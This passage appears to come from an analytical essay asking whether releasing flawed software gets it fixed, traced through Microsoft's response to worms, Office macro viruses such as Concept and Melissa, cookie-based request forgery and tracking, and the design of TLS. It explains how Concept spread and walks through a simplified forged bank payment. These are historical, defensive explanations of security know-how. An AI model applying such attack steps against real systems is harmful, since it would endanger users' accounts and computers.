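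The $100 million Microsoft spent on security reduced risk much sooner than it produced a fix. Nimda and "I Love You" didn't need buffer overflows, so Microsoft was responding to insecurity in general. Reviews, firewalls and faster patches were sensible purchases, but they still left overflows in new products. CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, later accepted that the spending had improved Microsoft's code but pointed to another overflow in newly written software. .NET code was memory-safe, but Microsoft had designed .NET before the worms, and it was not a replacement for the C and C++ in Windows.

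Rust is better evidence that releasing flawed software helps to get it fixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began sponsoring the language in 2009, partly because memory errors were so hard to avoid in a large C++ program. A company with a widely used, flawed product therefore helped pay for a fix suited to that kind of software. But people had known the principle since at least 1972, and Rust was not ready for general use until 43 years later. It also drew on academic research into safer languages. Wide use of C probably increased the demand for Rust, but this is weak evidence that releasing flawed software gets it fixed quickly.

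Wide use also made the fix much harder to adopt, and the delay lasted decades. Every year of programming in C added code that somebody would later have to replace, isolate or keep repairing, and new programs had to work with it. Even patches for single bugs didn't reach everyone. Naraine (2005) reported in *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* that Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, more than two years after Microsoft patched the bug the worm exploited.

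Microsoft could have provided some of the protection before the harm occurred. It had a firewall ready in 2001 and could have turned it on without further research, although it would have had to deal with programs that stopped working. In late 2001, it delayed the release of a central part of .NET until the one to two thousand people looking for security flaws were satisfied. The worms may well have made managers willing to accept that delay, but the engineers did the work before any customer was using the product.

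## Macro viruses and the default setting that changed after 27 years

Microsoft shipped Windows XP with its firewall off, and it was similarly slow to restrict macros, the small programs inside Word, Excel and other Office documents. Attackers began to abuse macros in 1995, but Microsoft did not block them by default across Office in files from the internet until 2022. Blocking them took little research and no new programming language, so the case is a good test of whether harm leads a company to change a setting that many of its customers rely on.

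### A document that carries a program

Macros automate routine office work. Microsoft (1999) gives the example of an expense form in Excel. A macro in the form might add up the claims and check them against a spending limit. Because the macro is stored in the document, anyone who receives the form can use it without installing anything. By 1999, people had developed more than 2.3 million "professional solutions" with Office, by Microsoft's count.

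The convenience is also the flaw. Someone who opens a letter expects to read it, but Word may also carry out commands from whoever wrote it. The Concept virus, which appeared in the summer of 1995, used this to spread. Gordon, in *What a (Winword.)Concept*, explains how it worked:

1. A user opened an infected document. Word looked for a macro named AutoOpen and ran it without asking.
2. The macro checked whether the computer already had the virus. If not, it copied itself into Normal.dot, the template that Word uses for new documents.
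3. One of the copied macros took over Word's Save As command.
4. Whenever the user saved a document with that command, the macro put the virus into it, ready for the next person who opened it.

Concept also contained a macro called PayLoad, which never ran and held only the remark "That's enough to prove my point". Gordon warned that a trivial change would make it do real damage, and that anyone could copy such simple techniques.

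Antivirus researchers had expected something like this, but it is less clear whether Word's designers had. The versions already on sale in August 1995 may therefore not count as products released with a known flaw, though every later version does.

### Microsoft's first response

In a document dated 31 August 1995, Microsoft (1995) called Concept a "prank macro" and an annoyance, and offered a tool to remove it. The tool was a Word document with an AutoOpen macro, so it depended on the same feature that the virus exploited.

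The tool also protected users only against Concept. By February 1996, CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, was warning of other macro viruses that the tool did not detect, including one that deleted files from the hard drive.

Michael Hebert, a Microsoft product manager, took the virus more seriously and called it "a wake-up call", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. Fewer than 0.5% of the Word users who called Microsoft for help were then reporting problems with it, but Microsoft had accidentally sent the virus to hardware manufacturers on a CD-ROM. Wells wrote in *Concept* in July 1996 that the virus seemed to have become the world's most common in less than a year, largely because Microsoft and another company had distributed it on CDs.

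### Melissa and the limits of a warning

As its next defence, Microsoft added a warning box in an update to Word 95 and kept it in Word 97. Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, traces how the warnings changed from Office 97 to Office 2013. The table combines that account with the situation before Office 97 and after Office 2013.

| Version | What a user saw on opening a document with an unsigned macro | How the user could run the macro |
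|---|---|---|
| Word 6 and early Word 95 | Nothing | An AutoOpen macro ran by itself |
| Office 97 | A warning that macros might harm the computer | Click "Enable Macros" |
| Word 2000, XP and 2003 | A notice that Word had disabled the macros | Change the security settings |
| Office 2007 | A bar leading to a screen that explained the risk | Open the screen, choose to enable, click OK |
| Office 2010 and 2013 | A bar with no explanation of the risk | Click "Enable Content" |
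| Office since the 2022 change, for files from the internet | A bar with no button to enable macros | Open the file's properties and tick "Unblock" |

The warning in Word 97 did not stop Melissa, a macro virus that began spreading on 26 March 1999. It arrived in an email from someone the recipient knew, with a message that began "Here is that document you asked for". CERT/CC, the computer emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that the macro emailed itself to the first 50 entries in each of the user's Outlook address books (CERT/CC, 1999). It also lowered Word's security settings, so Word would not warn the user about macros in documents opened later.

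A warning can persuade most people and still fail to stop a virus like this. Suppose each infected computer emails 50 new people, all of whom use Word and Outlook. If the warning persuades 90% of them to leave the macro off, the other five run it, and each of their computers infects five more. The outbreak shrinks only if the warning persuades more than 98% of recipients, because then each infected computer infects fewer than one other on average.

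Melissa infected more than a million personal computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999). Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Associated Press' *‘Melissa’ Virus Creator Sentenced to Prison* reports that both sides accepted in the federal plea agreement that it exceeded $80 million. The Irish Times' *Creator of Melissa virus jailed for 20 months* estimates it at $1.2 billion. For a million computers, that is $80 or $1,200 each.

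### The stricter default of 1999

A week after Melissa appeared, Microsoft announced that Word 2000 would disable macros by default unless they had a digital signature from a source the user trusted. A signature identifies who published a macro and shows whether anyone has changed it since. Excel and PowerPoint would still only warn users and let them choose whether to enable macros.

Melissa was at most a partial cause of this. CERT/CC's advisory, last revised two days before the announcement, already described Word 2000's security levels, so Microsoft had built them earlier. The outbreak may have influenced which level became the default.

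ILOVEYOU, which spread in May 2000, was a script, though people often remember it as another macro virus. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) explains that the email carried a separate file of commands, which the victim had to run. No Office document was involved, so stricter macro settings would not have stopped it. But like Melissa, it used Outlook's address book to reach new victims.

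Within five weeks of ILOVEYOU, Microsoft released an Outlook update that blocked risky attachments and required the user's permission before other programs could use the address book or send email. Steven Sinofsky, who ran Office, said in a company interview that reducing functionality was "an unprecedented step" (Microsoft, 2000). Asked why Microsoft hadn't built in these protections from the start, he replied that software makers can't know what attackers will target next. His answer resembles Böhme and Moore's case for waiting, but it is a weak excuse here because Melissa had used the same address book 13 months earlier.

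For some years afterwards, attackers paid Office much less attention. eWeek's *Why do Hackers Ignore MS Office as an Attack Target?* found few new threats to Office, all of which tried to exploit a hole Microsoft had patched in 2000. The stricter settings probably helped. But worms were also spreading through Windows itself at the time, so attackers may have had easier targets.

### "Enable Content"

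Microsoft then made macros easier to run. Office 2007 replaced the old notices with a bar across the top of the document, and Office 2010 added a single obvious "Enable Content" button to it. Dormann calls this "a step backwards". Users could find an explanation of the risk by clicking the words "Macros have been disabled", but Dormann, a professional security analyst, discovered this only while finishing the article.

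By 2014, macro malware was coming back. Attackers no longer needed a macro to run automatically, because they could persuade the reader to click the button that started it. Their documents often gave a plausible reason for clicking and included an arrow pointing to the button, according to Sophos' *That didn't last*. Virus Bulletin's *You are your own threat model* (2015) reported that attackers were using macros to download other malware, including Dridex and Dyre. In June 2016, CISA's *Increased Risks from Macro-Based Malware* warned American organisations about the resurgence.

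Macros were also more reliable for attackers than buffer overflows. An attack on a memory error may work only on particular versions of Windows and Office, and may fail if the computer has extra protections. A macro uses Office as Microsoft designed it, so it works almost everywhere. Better defences against memory errors may therefore have made macros more attractive to attackers. Tripwire cites Microsoft's claim, from about the same time, that 98% of threats aimed at Office used macros.

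### Why people click

A warning gives weak protection when most of the actions it interrupts are harmless. Suppose an accounts clerk opens 501 spreadsheets with macros each year, and one is malicious. The clerk sees the same warning every time, and has to click through it for the 500 genuine files to get any work done. The clerk also can't judge a macro without reading its code.

In The Register's *Ex-Microsoft Office chief reflects on early malware* (2020), Sinofsky recalled that people in the middle of a task essentially ignore warnings, and that "no one reads text when there is an OK button right there". Users complained about the interruptions early on. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Word Macro Viruses* (1998) includes a question from someone who never shared files and wanted Word to stop "prompting me all the time". Microsoft explained how to turn the warning off but advised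 against it.

Wells found a similar problem with an even older prompt, which asked users whether to save changes to Normal.dot. Refusing would have kept Concept out of the template, but the prompt didn't mention viruses and "Yes" was the default answer. Even users who knew the prompt might indicate a virus could mistakenly refuse a change they wanted.

This evidence comes from people who designed or studied the warnings, none of whom ran an experiment to measure how quickly users start ignoring them. But the success of the "Enable Content" documents suggests that the designers and researchers were broadly right. AI agents that ask users to approve each action have the same problem.

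### What changed in 2022

On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block macros in files from the internet by default. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) notes that macros were already blocked, but that users could remove the block with one click.

The new default relies on a label called Mark of the Web, which Windows attaches to downloaded files and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Office checks for the label and, if it finds one, shows a warning without an "Enable Content" button. A determined user can still remove the label through the file's properties. Macros also run if the file is in a trusted folder or is signed by a trusted publisher. The change is therefore a mitigation, but a much stronger one than another warning, because a user in a hurry can't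 enable macros by clicking a button in the warning.

Microsoft began testing the change with some customers in April. In July, it rolled the change back "following user feedback" while it improved usability, and promised that the pause was temporary. It announced on 20 July that the change would resume, according to Sophos' *Office macro security*, and the general rollout began a week later.

Companies had been able to get similar protection since 2016, when Microsoft gave administrators an option to block macros in files from the internet, but they had to turn it on. A company with a good security team might do so, but a small firm with no administrator probably wouldn't. Microsoft still doesn't offer the option in the edition of Office it sells for smaller businesses.

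### Where the attackers went

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, by the security company Proofpoint, reports that the use of attachments with macros in email attacks fell by about 66% from October 2021 to June 2022. Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used shortcuts or container files, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175%.

Some containers let attackers avoid the new block. Windows labelled the downloaded container as coming from the internet, but a spreadsheet inside might not have the label. The user who opened it would then see the old warning, with its button for enabling macros. Other attackers stopped using macros and sent Windows shortcuts, small files that can start a malicious program when opened. Campaigns with shortcuts rose by 1,675%, though a rise from only four campaigns to 71 would produce that figure. Wixey, in *Are threat actors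 turning to archives and disk images*, reports a similar move to containers in data from Sophos, another security company.

Proofpoint's count ended about four weeks before the general rollout, so it can't show how well the new default protected most users. Attackers seem to have changed their methods once they knew the new default was coming. Part of the drop may also have come from Microsoft's separate decision to disable an older kind of Excel macro, a change that took effect in Microsoft 365 by February 2022.

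The underlying numbers are also small. Campaigns using the main type of macro fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June, according to Computer Weekly, and Proofpoint says that a single large criminal group can noticeably affect its data. Its percentages also don't show whether attacks overall became less frequent or less damaging. The move to containers and shortcuts fits Böhme and Moore's model, in which the attacker always takes the cheapest route still open. Blocking a route helps if the next one costs attackers more or fools fewer people, but Proofpoint didn't measure either.

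### Why a simple setting took so long

Microsoft's business customers relied heavily on macros. When Microsoft restricted such features in its 2000 Outlook update, the change affected business software from Siebel and SAP, as well as handheld computers that synchronised with Outlook, according to InternetNews' *Experts Applaud Microsoft’s Security Moves*. Sinofsky recalled that breaking other people's programs went against the company's emphasis on compatibility.

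But most users probably didn't need macros from strangers. Dormann imagines an organisation of 10,000 people in which only ten, all in finance, use macros. A permissive default saves those ten some trouble and exposes the other 9,990 to attack. If an update broke their spreadsheets, the ten would notice and blame Microsoft. A victim of a malicious macro might instead blame the attacker or feel foolish for clicking. In 2000, Sinofsky blamed hackers for viruses and observed that ILOVEYOU wouldn't have spread if people hadn't opened the attachment.

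The losses fell mainly on Microsoft's customers and the people they emailed, though some of those customers also benefited from macros. A company that depended on macros might reasonably have accepted the risk. Under a strict default, it could still have run them by signing them or changing the setting, and everyone else would have been protected without doing anything.

The incentive premise therefore holds only in part. ILOVEYOU clearly led Microsoft to restrict Outlook, even though the restrictions had drawbacks for its customers. There is no comparable evidence of what led it to change the macro default. Macro malware had been back for about eight years by 2022. Microsoft declined to comment, and TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* found it unclear why the company acted when it did.

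Microsoft learned from wide use how people behave when a warning interrupts their work, which is harder to learn in a laboratory. But the company didn't apply the lesson consistently. If Sinofsky's recollections reflect what his team believed in 2000, Microsoft understood the problem a decade before it introduced the "Enable Content" button.

The uptake premise held up much better once Microsoft decided to act. The new default reached even the slowest of the main business update channels in January 2023, less than six months after the general rollout began. Removing PHP's unsafe database functions had taken about 17 years. Microsoft could change the behaviour of software already on people's computers. Nobody had to rewrite old documents, although some companies had to sign their macros or move them to trusted folders.

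Word 2000 already blocked unsigned macros by default and let companies approve the ones they needed. Microsoft could have extended that default to Excel and PowerPoint and kept it in 2010. The comparison premise fails because Microsoft didn't need another two decades of attacks to find a safer setting.

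## Web cookies and the industry that came to depend on them

Some companies depend for their income on a flaw in web cookies that lets advertisers track people from site to site, whereas few of the Office customers who complained when Microsoft restricted macros made a living from the danger macros posed. A 1997 internet standard required browsers to refuse the cookies used for this tracking unless the user chose to allow them, but Chrome, the most widely used browser, still accepts them by default. Cookies also have a security flaw that lets one website send requests to another as if the visitor had made them, but developers have repaired much of that flaw.

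### What a cookie does

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages, treats each request as unrelated to the ones before it. This keeps servers simple, but it makes it hard for an online shop to keep track of what a customer has put in the basket.

Lou Montulli, an engineer at Netscape, invented the web cookie in 1994. According to Digital Content Next, the invention came about because MCI, a telecoms company and Netscape client, wanted a virtual shopping cart. When someone first visits an online shop, its server includes a line such as `Set-Cookie: session=8f3a` in its reply. The browser stores this text and sends `Cookie: session=8f3a` with each later request to the shop, so the server can look up the right cart. Sites use the same method to keep people logged in.

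Montulli told Kihn (2019), in *Lou Montulli the man who invented the browser cookie*, that he wanted sites to remember people without being able to track them. He opposed a popular proposal to give every browser a permanent identity number. A browser returns a cookie only to the site that set it, or to related sites under the same domain name, so unrelated sites can't read each other's cookies.

But web pages often include images and other parts from other sites, and browsers attached cookies to the requests for those parts too. This caused both flaws. An attacker's page can trigger a request to a bank, and the browser will attach the bank's cookie. An advertiser whose images appear on thousands of sites can recognise the same browser on all of them.

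### A forged request

Zeller and Felten (2008), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, showed that an attacker could use this behaviour to transfer money out of accounts at ING Direct, then America's fourth-largest savings bank. A simplified attack works like this:

1. Alice logs in to her bank, and its server gives her browser a cookie that identifies her session.
2. While still logged in, she opens a page that an attacker controls.
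3. The page contains a line that is supposed to load an image: `<img src="//bank.example/pay?to=mallory&amount=500">`.
4. Her browser can't tell that the address isn't an image until it has fetched it, so it sends the request. Because the request is going to the bank, the browser attaches Alice's cookie.
5. The bank's server finds a valid cookie, treats the request as Alice's, and pays Mallory $500.

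The attacker never learns Alice's password or sees her cookie. Browsers prevent the attacker's page from reading the bank's reply, but by then the bank has made the payment. The attack on ING needed a longer series of requests to open a new account in the customer's name, add the attacker as a payee and send the money. ING's encrypted connections did not stop the attack, because the customer's own browser sent the requests. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* (Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2013) described browsers in this position as confused deputies and still ranked request forgery among the top threats on the web.

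### Tokens, encryption and a new default

A site can protect itself by putting a secret random value, called a token, in every form it sends out. The attacker's page can't read the bank's form, so the forged request arrives without the right token and the server rejects it. Zeller and Felten thought these flaws were "simple to fix" and persisted because developers didn't know about them. They found serious ones on four major sites after looking at about ten. They told The New York Times in September 2007 that its site exposed readers' email addresses, and the newspaper had fixed the flaw by October 2008.

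Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, found that tokens were hard to use correctly. Some sites leaked them, and others forgot to protect the login form. If the login form was unprotected, a dishonest shop could secretly log a customer in to the shop's own PayPal account, and the customer would add a credit card to that account instead of their own.

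Another defence against request forgery was to check the Referer header, which identifies the page that triggered a request. Barth and colleagues tested this with advertisements that reached 283,945 browsers. The header was often missing from unencrypted requests, which they attributed to networks blocking it to protect privacy. Efforts to avoid tracking had therefore made request forgery harder to stop. Barth and colleagues proposed a new header that would identify only the site, not the page.

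Frameworks helped spread the repair, as they had with SQL injection. Ruby on Rails, a popular framework, already included tokens in 2008. OWASP dropped request forgery from its top ten web risks in 2017, after finding it in only about 5% of applications.

Session cookies had a related weakness, because anyone who copied one could use it in place of a password. In 2010, many sites encrypted the login page but nothing after it, so the cookie crossed open Wi-Fi networks unencrypted. That October, the developer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser. It listed people on the same network who were logged in to popular sites and let its user take over an account with a double click.

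Facebook offered encryption for entire visits in January 2011 and made it the default for everyone by mid-2013. The timing suggests that Firesheep helped, which would support Schneier's argument that publicity gets flaws repaired. But Google had made full encryption the default in Gmail nine months before Firesheep, and the browser's part of the repair was even older. According to Kristol's *HTTP Cookies* (2001), Netscape's original specification included a "secure" setting that told browsers to send a cookie only over encrypted connections.

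Tokens and encryption protected only the sites that adopted them. The SameSite attribute, a label that a site can add to a cookie, eventually made it possible to protect sites that did nothing. If a cookie is labeled "Lax", the browser leaves it out of requests that other sites trigger, except when the visitor follows a link. Alice's browser would still send the request in step 4, but without her cookie, so the bank wouldn't pay.

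Chrome has supported SameSite since 2016, but at first sites had to opt in to the protection. In February 2020, Chrome began to treat cookies without a label as "Lax". Google paused the change in April to avoid breaking essential websites during the pandemic, then resumed it in July. Advertisers and other services that needed their cookies inside other sites' pages, such as some payment forms, could keep them working by labeling them "None".

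This repair is incomplete, because Safari and Firefox didn't make the same change that year and "Lax" doesn't protect a site that will make a payment when a visitor follows a link. Request forgery is third on MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous weaknesses, just below SQL injection, but neither flaw's rank is a good guide to how common it is on websites.

### The standard that browser makers ignored

Suppose a news site shows an advertisement from a company called ads.com. When the reader's browser fetches the advertisement, ads.com sends a cookie with it. This is a *third-party cookie*, because the reader never chose to visit ads.com. If the reader then opens a health site and a shoe shop that also use ads.com, the browser returns the same cookie each time, usually with the address of the page. The company may not know the reader's name, but it can build a list of what that person reads and buys.

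Montulli told Kihn that this was "a problem that I missed", so he did not knowingly ship the flaw in the first release. Others soon noticed it. In December 1995, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open organisation that writes internet standards, set up a small group to draft a precise specification for cookies. David Kristol of Bell Labs led the group, which included Montulli. Koen Holtman, a Dutch participant, worked out that third-party cookies could be used to build profiles of people, and persuaded the group that Europeans in particular would object. Kristol recalls that the group was at best dimly aware of advertising networks at the time.

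In February 1996, the group drafted a rule that browsers must refuse third-party cookies. A browser could offer a setting to allow them, as long as it was off by default. The specification was essentially complete within seven months, but the IETF took another seven to publish it, as RFC 2109, in February 1997. Over those 14 months, advertising networks, which had barely existed, became common.

The networks protested. Dwight Merriman of the advertising company DoubleClick argued that turning the cookies off by default was basically the same as banning them, because "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Kristol also expected most people to leave the default alone, and cites a study in which users rejected fewer than 1% of cookies. But he pointed out that the networks could still show advertisements without third-party cookies, though they would be less able to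 choose advertisements based on each person's browsing.

The IETF kept the rule in a revised standard in 2000, and the main browser makers ignored that as well. Netscape added a setting that blocked third-party cookies but left it off by default.

Kristol thinks the reason was commercial. Netscape and Microsoft gave browsers away and sold server software to companies that wanted advertising, so they did what those paying customers wanted. Montulli has given different reasons. AdExchanger's *The Magic Cookie, Longtime Enabler Of Ad Tech, Dies At 30* reports that he made an "agonizing" decision in 1996 to leave the cookies on. Users could see which companies had set cookies and could turn them off. He feared that without cookies, engineers would turn to *fingerprinting*, which identifies a computer from details such as its browser settings and is much harder for a user to control. Both explanations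 may be right. Montulli also co-authored RFC 2109, whose default his own company didn't adopt.

### What grew on the permissive default

Between 1996 and 2000, the number of web users rose from 20 million to 260 million and digital advertising revenue grew thirtyfold, according to AdExchanger. Because the audience grew thirteenfold, revenue per user only a little more than doubled, so much of the growth would probably have happened without third-party cookies. But advertising networks and publishers used these cookies to choose advertisements, measure results and limit how often someone saw the same one, and these systems became expensive to replace.

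When RFC 2109 came out, people asked Kristol whether he knew of any actual privacy violations, and he said no. In January 2000, news broke that DoubleClick, which had merged with the marketing database company Abacus Direct, had compiled profiles of 100,000 people without their knowledge and intended to sell them. A federal investigation followed. The episode only weakly supports the learning premise, because Holtman had predicted the danger four years earlier by reasoning about how cookies work.

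### Safari and Firefox change course

Apple's Safari was the first major browser to restrict third-party cookies by default. For years before 2013, it accepted cookies only from sites the user had visited. *Safari Trackers* (2012) describes several gaps in this rule. Yahoo, for example, ran its advertising service from the same domain as its popular websites, so it could track its visitors on other sites. An advertising company could also open its own page in a pop-up window, which counted as a visit.

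In 2013, Mozilla planned to add a similar rule to Firefox. ReTargeter's *Firefox and the Third-Party Cookie* reports that a lawyer for the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, called it a "nuclear first strike" against the industry. Mozilla then left the rule off by default in the beta version while it collected more data. Brendan Eich, one of Mozilla's founders, denied that this was a retreat. In *C is for Cookie* (2013), he explained that the rule would break sites that kept some of their content on a second domain, and would still allow tracking by any site the user had once opened by accident.

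The comments under Eich's post show that many others relied on third-party cookies. One came from a company whose order forms appeared inside retailers' websites. Someone who supported users at a large educational organisation warned that a plagiarism checker would stop working. A webmaster who earned "a nickel or a dime" per visit wrote that untargeted advertisements were almost worthless. Eich told another reader that Mozilla would not break Facebook on desktop computers. He had heard that many Safari users had responded to broken sites by allowing all third-party cookies, which left them with less protection than before.

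Mozilla also discussed in its planning notes whether the rule would favour Google and Facebook, which people visit directly, over small companies whose sites they never visit. Firefox didn't restrict third-party tracking cookies by default until 2019, according to internethistory.pages.dev's *The History of Cookies* (2026). Apple tightened Safari's rules from 2017, and in March 2020, 23 years after RFC 2109, Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default.

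Browser makers have since found a way to keep some embedded services working without allowing tracking. *Explaining CHIPS* (Rijo, 2026) describes *partitioned cookies*, which a browser stores separately for each site the user visits. A chat service embedded in two shopping sites would get a different cookie in each, so it could remember a conversation but couldn't link the two visits. However, Chrome partitions a cookie only if the company setting it requests this, and companies that want to track people have no reason to do so.

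### Chrome's long retreat

In January 2020, Google announced that Chrome would remove third-party cookies within two years. It planned to replace them with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox, which would let advertisers target groups of people and measure results with less tracking of individuals. It then postponed the removal three times.

Google makes Chrome and also sells advertising, which worried Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA (2025) describes third-party cookies as a "fundamental building block" for the publishers and advertising companies that compete with Google. It feared that Google would stop these rivals from tracking users while continuing to do so itself, and would make them depend on tools it controlled. In February 2022, the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google to consult other companies, treat rivals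 fairly and involve regulators in designing the tools. It did not order Google to keep the cookies.

In July 2024, Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and proposed to ask every user whether to keep them. Britain's privacy regulator was "disappointed" by the change, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*. In April 2025, Google dropped the plan to ask users as well. That October, it retired most of the main Privacy Sandbox tools, and the CMA released it from the commitments the same day because the plan that had caused concern no longer existed. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation had opposed the release, and some feared that Google might change its mind again.

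The tools had not been a good substitute. In tests, publishers earned materially less with them than with cookies, and fewer than 20% of sites had adopted the one that ran advertising auctions inside the browser. The regulator's contribution to the outcome is hard to judge, because Google might have given up on weak tools anyway. Movement for an Open Web, the campaign group behind the original complaint, claimed the result as a victory for itself and the open web, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

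In late 2026, Chrome users can still choose to block third-party cookies in the settings, as InternetUA's *У Chrome можна вимкнути активність у вебі та блокувати сторонні cookie* (2026) explains. KampaignLab's *The Privacy Sandbox and What Replaced It* (2026) finds that no new technology replaced the retired tools, and that the power to target advertisements has moved to companies with logged-in users and their own data.

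Blocking hasn't ended tracking in Safari either. Some trackers disguise themselves by operating under the name of the site a person is visiting, so Apple limits certain cookies to seven days. The limit also affected sites that weren't disguising trackers, and Rijo (2026), in an article on Safari 27.2, reports that Apple had to correct it in October.

### Who loses from a repair

Browser makers had the technical means to meet the uptake premise, since they had the repair for tracking in 1997 and later gained automatic updates to deliver it. But by then companies were making money from the flaw. Suppose blocking third-party cookies is worth 50 cents a year to each of 100 million users and costs each of 1,000 companies $30,000. The users would gain $50 million and the companies would lose $30 million, so the repair is worthwhile overall. But hardly anyone will campaign for 50 cents, while a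 company may well hire a lawyer to protect $30,000.

Some of those hurt by a repair may also have a fair complaint. Removing third-party cookies would have hurt Google's rivals partly because Google had so much other data, and the CMA had good reason to take that seriously. The competition problem would have been much smaller if these companies had never built their businesses on the cookies.

Request forgery is the best evidence against a general rule that wide use prevents repair. It involved the same cookies in the same browsers as tracking did, but in 2020 Google changed Chrome's default to stop forgery while postponing action on tracking. Hardly any legitimate business needed forged requests. Payment forms and advertisers that needed cookies on other companies' pages could keep them by adding a label, so the repair threatened nobody's income. Wide use seems to obstruct a repair when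 people earn money from the flaw itself, or when nobody can separate the flaw from something useful, as might happen if businesses came to rely on agents with broad permissions.

Safari shows that a repair with powerful opponents can still reach users if the company in charge doesn't depend on those opponents. Apple has never had a large advertising business, so it had much less to lose than Google. Netscape also had an opportunity to turn third-party cookies off before the opposition grew. When Kristol's group drafted that default in February 1996, DoubleClick had been incorporated for about a month, and very few companies would have lost anything.

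## The four histories compared with flaws caught before release

The 23-year wait for Safari to block all third-party cookies was not unusual among the four histories. In the table, "remedy" covers fixes and strong mitigations, and "so far" means up to 2026.

| | SQL injection | Memory-unsafe languages | Macro viruses | Tracking by cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flaw publicly known** | 1998 | 1972 | 1995 | 1996 |
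| **First mass harm** | 2008, half a million websites | 1988, Morris worm | 1999, Melissa | 2000, DoubleClick's profiles |
| **Remedy available** | 1992, parameters in ODBC | 2015, Rust | 1999, Word 2000's settings | 1997, RFC 2109 |
| **Remedy became the default** | 2015, PHP removed its unsafe functions | Not yet, though Rust passed C++ in Google's new Android code in 2025 | 2022, across Office | 2020 in Safari, not yet in Chrome |
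| **Years from knowledge to default** | 17 | 54 so far | 27 | 24 |
| **Years from mass harm to default** | 7 | 38 so far | 23 | 20 |
| **Years from remedy to default** | 23 | 11 so far | 23 | 23 |
| **What prompted the change** | Convenient frameworks, ageing code and probably breaches | Worms (for mitigations), memory errors in Firefox (for Rust) | Unclear | Browser makers with little advertising income to lose |
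| **Who bore most of the losses** | People whose data the sites held | Owners of infected computers | Office users and people they emailed | People whom advertisers tracked |

Some of these dates are a matter of judgement. Concept spread around the world before Melissa did, but it damaged nothing, so the table lists Melissa as the first mass harm from macros. Three of the remedies took exactly 23 years to become the default, but that is a coincidence. If we count Django's release in 2005 as the new default for SQL injection, the wait was 13 years. If we don't count the default for tracking cookies as changed until Chrome blocks them, the wait is 29 years so far.

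In all four cases, somebody had described the flaw at least four years before it caused widespread harm, so the harm didn't reveal it. This weakens the premise that developers learn about flaws by releasing software. Wide use did teach them other things, such as how readily office workers click through a warning.

Only one of the four histories in the table tests the fix premise. For three of the flaws, a remedy was available by the year of the first mass harm, so nobody had to search for one. Memory errors did require a search for a remedy, at least for operating systems and browsers, and the first stable version of Rust came 27 years after the Morris worm.

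The evidence for the incentive premise is also strongest for memory errors, because the worms of 2001 to 2004 made Microsoft spend heavily, though mostly on mitigations. In the other three cases, the safer default came 7 to 23 years after the first mass harm. A change made two decades later is hard to attribute to that harm.

Most of the delay came after a remedy existed, which counts against the uptake premise. The loss premise is also doubtful, because the people who could change the defaults bore little of the harm in any of the four cases.

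All four technologies in the table were already in wide use when most of the work on their flaws took place, so the table can't show whether the comparison premise is true. Testing the premise requires cases in which people seriously tried to break a product before its wide release.

### TLS, developed both ways

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. The IETF, which also wrote the cookie standards, has developed it in two ways. Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, call the older way "design, release, break, patch" and the newer one "design, break, fix, release".

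Netscape released the protocol's predecessor in 1995, and the IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. Researchers broke the released versions and the IETF patched them. But several of the attacks relied on weaknesses that somebody had already described, as van der Merwe (2018), in *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, recounts:

- TLS 1.0 let an attacker know in advance a value that would be part of the next message's encryption. A researcher had noticed the underlying problem in 1995, and in 2011 the BEAST attack used it to steal cookies.
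- The size of a compressed message can reveal something about its contents. A paper pointed this out in 2002, and the CRIME attack exploited it in 2012.
- An attacker could trick a browser and a server into using deliberately weak encryption. A 1996 paper hinted at attacks of this kind, and Logjam carried one out in 2015.

The gaps between warning and attack were 16, 10 and 19 years. The IETF also knowingly left one small weakness in place. The defence it added in TLS 1.1 against an earlier attack left slight differences in how long a server took to process messages, and the designers believed nobody could exploit them. The Lucky 13 attack exploited them in 2013. The definitive patch took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS.

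Van der Merwe observes that the people who designed and used TLS seemed to need a working attack before they would replace a weak design. This supports the incentive premise, because attacks on a released product led to changes that warnings on paper had not. It gives the learning premise less support, since the warnings already existed. But the inventors of BEAST and CRIME, who came from the hacker community, did work out how to exploit a theoretical weakness in practice by using malicious code in a victim's browser. This took a good understanding of how people used TLS.

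The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014 and asked researchers to attack the drafts. A team that included van der Merwe used a program called Tamarin to search the tenth draft for flaws in its logic. The team also examined a planned feature that would let a server ask a user to prove their identity partway through a connection. Combined with another part of the protocol, this feature would have let an attacker impersonate the user. The team told the IETF, and the next draft added the feature with the necessary repair, so no user was exposed to the attack.

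The designers also learned from earlier versions, dropping compression and several weak kinds of encryption that attackers had exploited. They borrowed heavily from a research protocol called OPTLS, which assumed that websites had a type of certificate few of them used. Adapting it to real websites created a new weakness, in which an attacker who gained access to a server's signing key just once could impersonate the server for a long time. The designers noticed this and changed the protocol before release, which made it somewhat slower.

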